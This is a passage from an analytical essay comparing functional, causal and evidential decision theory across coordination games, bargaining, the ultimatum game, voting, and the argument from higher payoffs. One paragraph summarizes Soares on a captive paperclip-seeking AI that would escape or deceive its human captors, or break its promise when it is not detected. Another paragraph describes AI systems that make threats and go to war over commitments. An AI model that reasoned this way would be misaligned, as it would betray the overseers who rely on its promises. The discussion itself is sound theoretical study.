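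Topper compares reading a player's intentions with judging her by her reputation. If she can't fully hide a plan to defect, she can lose the other player's trust in the current round. A CDT agent protects a reputation based on her past moves because her present move will affect it. But her present move can't change what her opponent has already read of her intentions, so she defects in the last round and in any game played once. An FDT agent still cooperates in those cases if her opponent is a copy of her, or has accurately predicted her and will cooperate only if she does.

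Kreps and colleagues' players also need some doubt about each other to cooperate, and they stop once it is common knowledge that both are rational and selfish. FDT copies can be equally selfish, but they cooperate because they know that they share a decision procedure, and doubt about this makes their cooperation less secure.

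## Coordination, chicken and bargaining

Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so both want their shared procedure to choose cooperation. Other games have several equilibria, and the players may prefer different ones.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt stag or hare. A hare is worth 3, and a hunter can catch one alone. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each, while a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

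A CDT agent who thinks the other hunter will hunt stag with probability p values stag at 4p and hare at 3, so she hunts stag only if p is above 3/4. This is true even if she knows the other hunter is her copy. Suppose she starts with even odds on what each of them will do and deliberates as Joyce describes. She then values stag at 2, so she leans toward hare. She expects her copy to lean the same way, which lowers the value of stag further, and both end up hunting hare.

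In the stag hunt, exact copies who follow FDT hunt stag, because each gets 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare. EDT agents do the same. A causal decision theorist has less to object to here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because stag is also the best reply to a partner who hunts stag. Both hunting stag is the better equilibrium, and CDT allows it but gives the hunters no reason to expect it.

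If the FDT agent isn't sure that she faces a copy, her choice also depends on how likely she thinks a stranger is to hunt stag. Suppose the other hunter is a copy with probability d and otherwise a stranger who is equally likely to hunt either animal. Hunting stag is then worth 4 × (d + (1 − d)/2) = 2 + 2d, so she does it if d is above 1/2. If strangers hunt stag 70% of the time, d only has to be above 1/6. In the prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed gain and loss, the threshold for d didn't depend on what a stranger was likely to do.

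Shared reasoning can also lead to better outcomes in games whose only equilibrium is bad for everyone. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents who each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, which is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for the one who chose the lower quality. If they tie, they split the bonus. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent who drops to 6 gets 10. Undercutting the other agent by 1 is also better at every other level above 0, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get 2. Two copies of an FDT agent would both choose 7 and get 9 each.

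### Chicken

In chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can yield or drive straight on. The table shows one driver's payoffs.

| | The other yields | The other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| She yields | 3 | 1 |
| She drives straight | 6 | 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver yields and the other drives straight. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each drives straight with probability 3/4. Yielding is then worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, and driving straight is worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The drivers crash with probability 9/16.

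FDT copies who can't randomize get 3 each if both yield and 0 if both drive straight, so they yield. If they can randomize independently, and each drives straight with probability x, each expects 3 + x − 4x². This reaches its maximum of 3.0625 when x is 1/8. Driving straight occasionally helps because when one drives straight and the other yields, their payoffs of 6 and 1 add up to more than the total of 6 they get when both yield. A CDT agent who expected the other driver to go straight with probability 1/8 would always go straight herself, since she would expect 5.25 from going straight and only 2.75 from yielding.

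The copies would do better still by taking turns, which would average 3.5 each. In a single game, they can't arrange for one to yield and the other to drive straight, because the same procedure with the same input gives both the same instruction. Private coins let them act differently, but neither driver sees the other's coin, so with x at 1/8 they make different moves only about 22% of the time. If they could compare coins before driving, they could keep tossing until the results differed and let the one with heads go straight, which would give each an expected payoff of 3.5.

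The drivers could also coordinate using any difference that both can see, such as the numbered cards in the game with red and green buttons. The plan "straight with card 1, yield with card 2" is worth an average of 3.5 to an agent who doesn't yet know her card. If she draws card 2, she gets only 1, but driving straight would get her 0, so she still has a reason to yield. Even a CDT agent would follow the plan once she expected the other driver to do so.

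The reverse plan is just as good on average, and copies who break the tie the same way pick the same plan. But if they know their cards from the start and each wants money only for herself, each prefers the plan that favors her own card. They can agree only if each gives weight to the payoffs in the other role, as players with unequal roles had to.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, such as the stag hunt, the players want the same outcome and only need a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, such as chicken, they want different outcomes, and each may take risks to get the one she prefers. DiGiovanni thinks that people who are impressed by solutions to collective action problems often assume that these solutions will also work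 for bargaining problems.

### An opponent who has committed to driving straight

Now suppose the other driver isn't a copy of the FDT agent. He has removed his steering wheel, and she can see that he will drive straight. She gets 1 if she yields and 0 if she doesn't.

If his steering wheel came off by accident, or if he drives straight no matter who he faces, her decision procedure did not affect what he did. She therefore yields, as a CDT agent would.

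But he may have removed the wheel because he predicted that she would yield on seeing it gone. In that case, his commitment depends on the output she is now choosing. If her procedure returned "drive straight" for this observation, he would have foreseen a crash and kept his wheel. If both drivers would then have yielded and received 3 each, driving straight is worth 3 to her and yielding is worth 1. She therefore drives straight, and a driver who predicts this correctly keeps his wheel.

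She may not know which kind of driver she faces. Let a be the probability that his commitment depends on her policy in this way. The policy of refusing is worth 3a, because she crashes into the drivers whose commitment doesn't depend on it, and the policy of yielding to committed drivers is worth 1. She should refuse if a is above 1/3. She has to estimate a without counting the missing wheel as evidence, because an accurate predictor would have kept his wheel if he expected her to refuse.

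If a is 1/2, she refuses to yield, and half the time she drives into a car that was never going to turn. MacAskill's objection to taking the box with the bomb also applies here, because when she sees the missing wheel, she can be certain that yielding is better for her. The policy also gives her opponents a reason to make deliberate commitments look like accidents.

Nate Soares makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. An FDT agent defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. But suppose only 10% of her opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. She should then cooperate with the rocks, so her best move against a rock depends on who else she might have met. With the million-dollar payoffs, cooperating with the rocks costs her $100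 per game on average and gains her $899,100.

### Commitment races

If each driver can commit, each wants to do so before the other. *The Commitment Races problem*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the danger of this for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent makes threats when she expects others to submit, and she submits to credible threats. In chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel gets 6 and leaves the other with 1. If both throw theirs out before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

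Which agent counts as first depends on how much each has learned about the other when she commits, rather than on clock time. If an agent has not yet committed when she works out that her opponent will be committed, she is already second, even if the two won't meet for years.

An FDT agent seems better protected, since she can refuse to give way to commitments that depend on her policy. But Kokotajlo argues that becoming updateless, which means choosing policies without updating on observations, is like making many commitments at once, and no real agent can foresee all their consequences. An agent who thinks for longer will choose better commitments, but meanwhile she may learn of commitments that others have made. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

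Agents can end up badly off in this way even if they all intend to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who makes unreasonable demands. One judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they go to war when they meet.

An example shows how these two standards can conflict. Ann and Ben have to divide 100 tokens, and they get nothing if they can't agree. Each token is worth 1 to Ann. Ben can use only 50 tokens, each worth 2 to him.

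- The Nash solution makes the product of the two players' gains as large as possible. Ann and Ben get 50 tokens each, for gains of 50 and 100.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most she could have gained. Both could have gained at most 100, so Ann gets about 67 tokens and Ben about 33, for gains of about 67 each.

If Ann has committed to accept no less than 67 tokens and Ben no less than 50, both get nothing. Each can defend their own demand with a respectable theory of fairness and consider the other's greedy.

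An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and commit more carefully. Kokotajlo answers that they would all benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each still gains by committing early. The post presents disaster as a serious possibility but doesn't claim that it is likely.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made the narrower claim that the proposed method can keep the conflict small if the two sides' demands overlap only slightly.

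DiGiovanni accepts that a suitable kind of updateless agent could avoid thoughtless commitments, such as a demand she made because she had never heard of the other side's standard of fairness. But two updateless agents who both refuse to respond to each other's demands are still playing chicken. With the payoffs above, an agent who treats her opponent's move as independent of her own should drive straight if she thinks he will yield with probability above 1/4. The two agents may not start with the same probabilities, so both may think this and drive straight.

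### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The game models bargaining without competing offers. In an example from the online entry *ultimatum game*, the only person in town selling a used car values it at $5,000, and the only buyer values it at $8,000. Any price in between benefits both, but they may fail to agree on one.

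A CDT responder accepts $1 because refusing would leave her with nothing. An EDT responder, who already knows the offer, also accepts. A proposer who knows this and has to offer a whole number of dollars offers $1 and keeps $9.

The entry considers a responder who follows logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT. If a CDT proposer can predict her perfectly, she can make $9 the least she will accept. He can't change her policy, so he offers her $9 and keeps $1. If they swap roles, she offers him $1. She gets $9 in both roles, but only because her opponent is the only one who adapts.

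Two FDT agents splitting $10 in an ultimatum game can't both get $9. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act". The proposer would ideally have precommitted to offering $1, and the responder to refusing anything below $9. Their description doesn't determine whose commitment comes first.

Yudkowsky suggested that a responder who thinks $5 is fair should accept lower offers only some of the time, and just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. If she refused them all, she would get nothing from a proposer who honestly believed that $4.99 was fair. But proposers who could predict that she would accept them all would never offer $5.

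If he offers $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. He then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount he would have received from a fair offer. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that she doesn't try to destroy everything he stands to gain, because his offer may have been an honest mistake.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives (5/(10 − q))^1.01 as the responder's probability of accepting an offer of q dollars when q is below 5. The exponent makes the proposer's expected payoff fall slightly as he offers less. The table compares this rule with experimental acceptance rates from the ultimatum game entry.

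| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer then expects | Acceptance by people | Proposer then expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers far more harshly than the rule requires. The entry suggests that this could make sense if some responders are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, but some accept it with probability 0.9. A proposer who offers $3 expects $4.90 from the first group and $6.30 from the second. If more than one responder in 14 is lenient, he does better by offering $3 to everyone than by offering $5. The stricter responders have to refuse more often to remove that advantage.

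People also accept $2 much more readily when the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. An agent who refuses low offers in order to get better ones would do the same, since refusing couldn't have brought her a better offer here. According to the entry, this suggests that people behave somewhat like agents who know that others are reasoning about them. But people might simply be reacting to the proposer's intentions, and a proposer who offers the most he can has shown no ill will.

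The rule can also protect players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and one player announces that she will cooperate in two rounds out of three as long as her opponent always cooperates, but will defect forever if he ever defects. If he accepts, he gets 4 every three rounds and she gets 7. A CDT agent accepts, because constant defection would give him only 3. Under Yudkowsky's rule, if he thinks her fair share is 6, he accepts with probability 0.74 and otherwise always defects. She then expects about 5.96, less than the 6 she would get by proposing equal shares.

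### The price of disagreeing about fairness

Two agents who honestly disagree about what is fair will sometimes waste money under this rule. If the proposer believes he deserves $6 and the responder believes he deserves $5, his expected payoff is $4.99 and hers is $3.33. Together they lose an average of $1.68 of the $10. According to Arbital, Stuart Armstrong proved that some waste is unavoidable for any bargaining method with certain properties. One of these, according to the ultimatum game entry, is that nobody gains by lying about what they value.

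Yudkowsky described an earlier version without dice in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent may accept less than her fair share, but only if the other side also ends up with less than she considers fair for him. Suppose she thinks 12 each is fair, her opponent thinks the fair split is 11 for her and 13 for him, and both get 8 if they don't agree. She shouldn't accept 11 for herself and 13 for him, since that would reward him for his opinion. She can accept 10 for herself and 11 for him, because he would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

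In a comment on the post, Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. She would then get 11 and her opponent 12, which is better for both. A further comment objects that under Armstrong's rule, a player's opinion of his opponent's fair share sets her payoff without affecting his own, so he can lower hers out of spite, or threaten to, and lose nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, his own payoff falls a little with every step he takes away from what she thinks is fair.

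### Where the standard of fairness comes from

Both methods need a standard of fairness to start from. Yudkowsky's post assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. For the ultimatum game, he suggests the Shapley value, which averages what each player adds across all the orders in which the players could join. Neither player can get anything alone, so whoever joins second adds the whole $10, and each player's average is $5.

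This is harder when the payoffs aren't in dollars, because the players then have no common scale for comparing their gains. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't need one, but Ann and Ben still got different answers from them.

Arbital acknowledges that nobody has derived a standard of fairness from FDT's principles, and that doing so may be impossible. It argues that a standard can still be stable, because if everyone follows Yudkowsky's rule, nobody gains by claiming more than others think she deserves or by settling for less.

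But the same would be true of an unequal standard. Suppose everyone believed that the proposer deserved $7. A responder who insisted on $5 would gain nothing, because proposers following the same rule would give in only often enough to leave her with an expected $3 at most. Yudkowsky's rule therefore helps to preserve whichever standard people already share. Standards also differ between real groups. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes experiments in which two groups differed in their willingness to lose money to punish unfair offers. Almost half of the Kenyan farmers who took part rejected offers of 30% of the money.

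How a player should respond to an unfair demand also depends on whether someone is making it. According to the ultimatum game entry, a proposer who meets a robot programmed to refuse anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55% of the time if someone designed the robot to bargain. The designer then expects no more than $4.95 and has no reason to build such robots. But a farmer shouldn't refuse to harvest a field just because its yield is unfairly small, since the farmer's policy doesn't affect the yield. The same reasoning applies to the case of the car whose wheel fell off by accident.

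### Whether FDT agents can expect good bargains

Soares argues that agents who follow theories like FDT cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. He wrote to correct the belief that such agents are friendly to one another or to people. In his example, humans hold captive an AI system that wants only paperclips, and they offer to release it if it will later give them half the universe. He thinks the AI would in reality escape or deceive them, but he sets that aside to examine the bargain.

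The system has a reason to keep its promise only if the humans' decision to release it depends on whether it will. Suppose they can't fully understand how it thinks, and release it because they guess it has a 50% chance of paying. They would also release a treacherous system that looked the same to them, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that paid. The humans are like a driver who can't read the hitchhiker's face. Even if they could tell whether the system would pay, they couldn't expect a fair share unless they could also tell how much it would pay and based their decision on that amount.

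This explains why weak bargainers shouldn't rely on an FDT agent's goodwill, but not how two capable FDT agents would treat each other. Based on the results about cooperation between programs that read each other's code, the ultimatum game entry suggests that rational agents might also find an elegant and stable way to divide $10.

DiGiovanni disputes the common suggestion that an agent can solve the problem by committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. This works if nearly everyone does the same, or if her counterpart adjusts his demands to hers. But she has made her policy independent of his demands so that he can't exploit her, and he may have done the same for the same reason.

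She also cannot assume that setting her output to "demand a fair share" sets his. The objection from approximations applies here too, and two agents who both accept FDT may also model the situation differently or notice different evidence. DiGiovanni gives a reason to expect such differences especially in bargaining. Although one method of arithmetic can be best for everyone, the best way to bargain depends on the other party, so capable agents with different histories may learn different methods.

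DiGiovanni also doubts that agents would always agree to the method of stepping down from a fair outcome to worse ones. Suppose an AI system called Clippy is confident that another, called Friendly, will back down. If Clippy agrees to the method, Friendly no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need proof of what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is hard to provide. DiGiovanni still thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to the claim that they are sure to.

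FDT's formula doesn't settle the dispute. To value an output, an FDT agent needs to know how her opponent's move depends on it. Against a copy she already knows this, and against FairBot she can work it out from the code. But if her opponent is also choosing his policy based on how hers depends on it, neither agent has a fixed dependence to start from. The ultimatum game entry acknowledges that nobody has derived a solution for two such agents "from scratch in any plausible system", even when they are only dividing $10.

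## Games with many players

When only some of the other players in a large group reason as an FDT agent does, she has to judge whether there are enough of them to make cooperation worthwhile.

### A public goods game

Each of n players has one unit of money, which she can keep or give to a common fund. The organiser multiplies the gifts by m, which is more than 1 but less than n, and shares the total equally among all n players. A player who gives her unit therefore gets back only m/n of it. With two players, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

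Suppose there are 100 players and m is 5. A player who gives her unit gets back 0.05 from it and so loses 0.95, whatever the others do. A CDT agent therefore keeps her unit. If everyone does the same, each ends up with 1 instead of the 5 each would have if everyone gave.

Now suppose that k players, including an FDT agent, depend on the same procedure. If it returns "give", she pays 1 and gets back k × m/n from the group's gifts. She gives if this is more than 1, so k must be above n/m. Here n/m is 20, so the group must have at least 21 players. Gifts from players outside the group don't affect her choice, because she receives her share of them either way.

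The required share of the players is 1/m, however many there are. If m is 5, she needs one fifth of them to share her procedure, whether there are a hundred players or a million. If she is unsure who shares it, only the expected number matters, because every extra gift adds the same amount. With 100 players, a one-in-four chance that all 99 others share it is enough, even if otherwise none do, because the expected number, including her, is then 25.75 and she needs only 20.

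When 21 players give, each of them ends up with 1.05 and each of the 79 others with 2.05. The FDT agents still do slightly better than if they had all kept their money. However, because everyone shares every gift, selection would favor the players who keep their money, as it favored defectors when FDT agents couldn't recognize one another.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper suggests that FDT is worth spreading because people do better the more of them follow it. In this game, that is true only above the threshold. Going from 5 FDT agents to 20 changes nothing, and once there are 21, those who haven't adopted the theory gain the most.

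### Games that need everyone, or only one

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions. In their ten-voter election, voting costs $1,000 and a full turnout earns each voter $1,000,000. FDT agents who reason alike compare the $999,000 each would gain if they all voted with the nothing each would gain if they all stayed at home. Yudkowsky and Soares expect CDT agents to stay at home unless they are already convinced that the others will vote.

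A CDT agent votes if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other nine will all vote. If she thinks each of them independently has a 50% chance of voting, the chance that all nine vote is 1 in 512, which is enough. All ten voting and nobody voting are both Nash equilibria, so the game is a stag hunt with ten players. CDT permits the good outcome here, but it rules out giving in the public goods game.

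Hofstadter describes a similar game with less generous payoffs, which he calls Wolf's dilemma after the friend who invented it. Each of twenty people can press a button to receive $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A CDT agent holds back only if she thinks the chance that all nineteen others will do so is above 10%. If the others choose independently, each has to be about 89% likely to hold back.

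Hofstadter worries that a tiny doubt could grow. A player who wavers slightly will suspect that the others are wavering too, which gives her a better reason to press, and she will expect them to realize this as well. Twenty FDT copies avoid this problem because they compare the $1,000 each gets if all hold back with the $100 each gets if all press. If three of the twenty players are instead strangers who toss coins to decide whether to press, holding back is still worth $125 on average to a copy, more than the $100 from pressing. With four such strangers it is worth only $62.50, so the copies all press.

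In another of Hofstadter's games, twenty people can each send in their name, and a person wins a billion dollars if she is the only one who does. Copies who all make the same choice win nothing, whether or not they send their names. Their best shared plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send her name only if one particular number comes up. There is then about a 38% chance that exactly one of them sends her name, so each has about a 1.9% chance of winning.

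A CDT agent whose die roll means she should refrain will send her name anyway if she expects the others to follow their rolls, because there is a 38% chance that nobody else will send theirs. An FDT agent reasons that if her procedure returned "send anyway", everyone would send and nobody would win. Refraining also wins her nothing once she has seen the roll, but she prefers it because she doesn't update on the roll and so still counts the 1.9% chance of winning that the plan gave her.

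### Voting in a large election

In an ordinary election, a party needs many votes, but not everyone's. Suppose voting costs a supporter of party A $10 worth of time, and a victory for A is worth $1,000 to her. Suppose also that A's lead among the other voters is equally likely to be any whole number from 25,000 behind to 24,999 ahead. Each extra vote for A then raises its chance of winning by 1 in 50,000.

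A CDT agent values her own vote at $1,000 / 50,000, or two cents, so she stays at home. An FDT agent asks how many of A's supporters would vote if her procedure returned "vote" and stay at home if it didn't. If there are k of them, including her, voting is worth 2 × k cents to her and still costs her only $10, so she votes if k is above 500.

Topper says that CDT makes virtually all votes pointless, but this depends on what is at stake. In this election, a CDT agent would vote if she valued victory at more than $500,000, which she might if she cared about how the result would affect millions of other people.

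The harder question for an FDT agent is whose votes to count along with her own. Topper argues that if the agent stays at home, the people whose ideas are most like hers become the least likely to vote. But people can share her political opinions without sharing the reasoning that decides whether she votes. Some of them vote out of habit or duty and would turn out whatever her decision procedure returned.

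Some of her opponents may also reason about voting just as she does. If her reasoning would bring out 800 supporters of party A and 400 of party B, A gains a net 400 votes. That gain is worth $8 to her, so she should stay at home.

She could reply that supporters of B have different goals and therefore give the procedure a different input, so setting her own output doesn't make them vote. But suppose the two groups are the same size, and she chooses a policy as if she didn't yet know which party she supports, as the players with unequal roles did. If both groups vote, their votes cancel and everyone is $10 poorer. If only one group votes, its gain in the election is the other's loss, and the average loss is still $5. The best policy is for everyone to stay at home. Choosing by policy can therefore remove the reason to vote that FDT was supposed to give her.

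An FDT voter could not learn from past election results how many votes depend on hers. Hofstadter imagines a county in New Hampshire and another in California that have voted alike for years because similar pressures act on both electorates. A forecaster could use one county's results to predict the other's, but an FDT agent in New Hampshire would still need to know whether anyone in California was using the same decision procedure as she was. Nobody has a general method for finding such dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate them in their ten-voter example.

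### How people decide in these games

In 1983, Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with twenty of his friends. Each had to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that one choice applied against each of the nineteen others. The payoffs for each pairing were again $5, $3, $1 and $0. He told them to win as much money as they could for themselves, without worrying about whether others won more.

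Hofstadter hoped that his friends would be superrational and all cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated.

| | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty cooperate | $57 | – |
| All twenty defect | – | $19 |
| Actual result | $15 | $43 |

Several defectors gave the dominance argument. One of them, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it. Another, Scott Buresh, was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that the others were too, so he expected six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that defectors would earn about three times as much as cooperators, so he defected. He had used his own inclinations to predict everyone else's, but he didn't consider that the others might also make this calculation and defect.

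An FDT agent in this game would have cooperated only if a fairly large group reasoned as she did. Suppose six others were going to cooperate whatever happened. If nine more shared her decision procedure, she would get $45 by cooperating and $43 by defecting. With only eight, she would do better to defect.

An FDT agent would probably not have found nine such players. Of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports, one had tossed a coin, one said he would feel better about himself, and one didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector. An FDT agent who knew how the others were deciding would therefore have defected too. The result counts against Hofstadter's expectation that intelligent people would think alike, but not against FDT.

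In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. They applied the idea to voting, according to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of student notes on the paper. Participants imagined supporting Party A in a country with two parties, each with 4 million supporters, and another 4 million independents.

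The researchers gave one group of participants the theory that independents would decide the election, because the two parties' supporters would turn out in equal numbers. They told the other group that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win. A single vote has equally little effect on the result in both cases. But in the second case, a supporter can take her own decision to vote as a sign that others like her are voting and that her party will win.

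Participants in the second group were more willing to vote. They were also more likely to think their decision would affect other supporters of Party A, a belief that Quattrone and Tversky called the voter's illusion. Wikisum objects that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire. The second theory may also have made turnout seem more important in general, which could have had the same effect.

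An FDT agent might vote in the second case too, but she wouldn't think she was influencing anyone. The paper's other experiment shows a clearer difference between her and the participants. Quattrone and Tversky had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some that people with healthy hearts could bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the reverse. After exercising, most participants kept their arm in the water for longer or shorter than before, whichever suggested a healthy heart.

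The subjects' hearts didn't depend on their decision procedures, so an FDT agent would have ignored the supposed link between her choice and her heart, as she does in the smoking lesion problem. If the same way of thinking explains both experiments, people who vote for this reason aren't following FDT, because they are choosing what would be good news whether or not anything depends on their choice.

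Topper sees FDT in the common reply to people who don't vote, "If everyone thought like that, then nobody would vote!" This may describe how some people think, but it doesn't show that they think well, since a causal decision theorist can consider this reasoning a common mistake. Similarly, the fact that fourteen of Hofstadter's participants defected doesn't show that defecting is rational. To settle which choice is rational, someone would have to show which connections between choices an agent should count, which a survey can't do.

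### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Topper also claims that FDT does better in a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two-thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they all realise this and guess 33, the best guess is about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the only equilibrium. In a Danish newspaper's contest with 19,196 entrants, the winning guess was 21.6.

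In Topper's simulation, a third of the population guesses at random, a third are CDT agents and a third are FDT agents. The FDT agents take all three types into account and assume that the other FDT agents will make the same guess as they do. The CDT agents consider only the random guessers and the FDT agents. Writing C and F for the two guesses gives two equations:

- C = 2/3 × (50 + F)/2
- F = 2/3 × (50 + C + F)/3

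The solution is C = 23.68 and F = 21.05. The average of all guesses is then 31.58, and two-thirds of that is 21.05, so the FDT agents guess exactly right.

They win because the CDT agents leave a third of the population out of their forecast. CDT doesn't require this omission, since a CDT agent can use her own reasoning to predict what other CDT agents will guess, just as she can be certain that her twin will defect.

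If both types predicted everyone correctly, they would make the same guess, g. It would satisfy g = 2/3 × (50 + 2g)/3, which gives g = 20. The average would be 30, so both types would be exactly right and FDT would have no advantage.

A CDT agent could reach this guess by the kind of deliberation Joyce describes. If she first supposes that the average guess will be 50, her best guess is 33.3. She then expects the other CDT and FDT agents to guess 33.3 too, which lowers her best guess to 25.9, then 22.6, and eventually 20. In the stag hunt, such deliberation could lead two CDT agents to the worse equilibrium, but here it can stop at only one guess.

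The scoring also magnifies the CDT agents' mistake. Each agent's payoff is 1 divided by her error, capped at 1,000. If the random guesses average exactly 50, an FDT agent gets 1,000 in the first round and a CDT agent, who is off by 2.63, gets 0.38.

The population settles at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents, even if it starts with 80% CDT agents. Once the random guessers have died out, both types guess 0 and do equally well. Mutation keeps bringing back a few random guessers, which gives the FDT agents a small advantage again.

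Topper acknowledges the simulated CDT agents are "perhaps rather shallow" because they don't model one another. He expects that any causal model they used would be imperfect and that FDT agents would still do better. But his FDT agents predict the CDT agents' guess exactly, and he gives no reason why a CDT agent couldn't do the same calculation.

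## Whether higher payoffs show that a decision theory is better

FDT agents often end up richer than CDT agents, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the main reason to accept FDT. They say that followers of all three theories would be pleased to hear that a daughter they love follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They think it would be strange if loving parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

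Their argument from performance has five steps:

1. A theory of rational choice should help an agent get what she wants.
2. We can therefore compare theories by giving their followers the same problem and seeing who gets more on average.
3. FDT agents get $1,000,000 each against their copies, while CDT agents get $1,000. FDT agents also do better in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.
4. No rival does better than FDT in any problem that treats agents fairly.
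5. So FDT is the better theory of rational choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by their payoffs rather than by dominance, because each theory has its own version of dominance. Defecting dominates if the agent holds her copy's move fixed, but cooperating dominates if she treats the copy's move as changing with her own. Comparing payoffs looks more neutral, but it assumes that the agents face the same problem, which critics deny.

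### Holding the opponent fixed

Replacing two CDT copies with two FDT copies changes both players, and the agent's payoff rises by $999,000, from $1,000 to $1,000,000. This gain comes entirely from her opponent's switch to cooperating. If only her opponent switched, her payoff would rise by $1,000,000, to $1,001,000. If she then switched too, it would fall by $1,000.

Suppose we replace only the agent and keep her opponent the same. If the opponent is a stranger whose choice doesn't depend on hers, FDT and CDT agents both defect and earn the same. A CDT agent can earn more if the opponent is an FDT agent who cooperates because he believes he is playing a copy of himself. A real copy would also cooperate and get $1,000,000, while a CDT agent secretly put in the copy's place would defect and get $1,001,000.

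The same thing happens when the copying is slightly faulty, for example when each agent's opponent matches her choice 99% of the time, whichever choice she makes.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | $1,000,000 (99% of games) | $0 (1% of games) | $990,000 |
| CDT agents | $1,001,000 (1% of games) | $1,000 (99% of games) | $11,000 |

CDT agents earn $1,000 more than FDT agents whether their opponent cooperates or defects. But FDT agents earn far more overall because they meet 99 times as many cooperators.

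*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents this dispute as a dialogue about Newcomb's problem between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. In a draft of the paper, Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. Chloe eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. A causal decision theorist could read the table similarly, since each CDT agent made $1,000 more than she would have by cooperating, given her opponent's move.

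A defender of FDT can answer that the decision problem includes playing against one's own copy, so a CDT agent given the FDT agent's opponent would face a different problem. We also don't usually hold an opponent's moves fixed when we judge a player. Someone who earns more against tit-for-tat by cooperating deserves credit for the cooperation she gets in return. A causal decision theorist agrees about tit-for-tat, because there the player's moves cause her opponent's, but still holds a copy's move fixed.

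The defender has a better case with FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. FairBot is the same program whoever plays against it, so CDT agents don't face a worse opponent than FDT agents do. Yet an FDT agent gets $1,000,000 if FairBot can prove that it will cooperate, while a CDT agent gets $1,000. The causal decision theorist can still hold FairBot's move fixed, but FairBot would have cooperated with any agent it could prove would cooperate, so it is harder to call the CDT agent unlucky.

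### Rewards for irrationality

The best-known reply to the argument from performance comes from Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). People who take one box in Newcomb's problem taunt those who take both by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis answers that he never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to take when he chose; "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He says the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, meaning that the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

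Lewis wondered whether one-boxers have to accept this answer. If a good enough predictor could make any kind of rational agent poor, being poor would not show that an agent is irrational. He concluded, with regret, that followers of EDT can reject this answer.

To see why, suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million only if he predicts the choice that EDT condemns. With $1,000 in the visible box, EDT condemns taking one box if doing so raises the probability of the million by less than 0.001. There are three possibilities:

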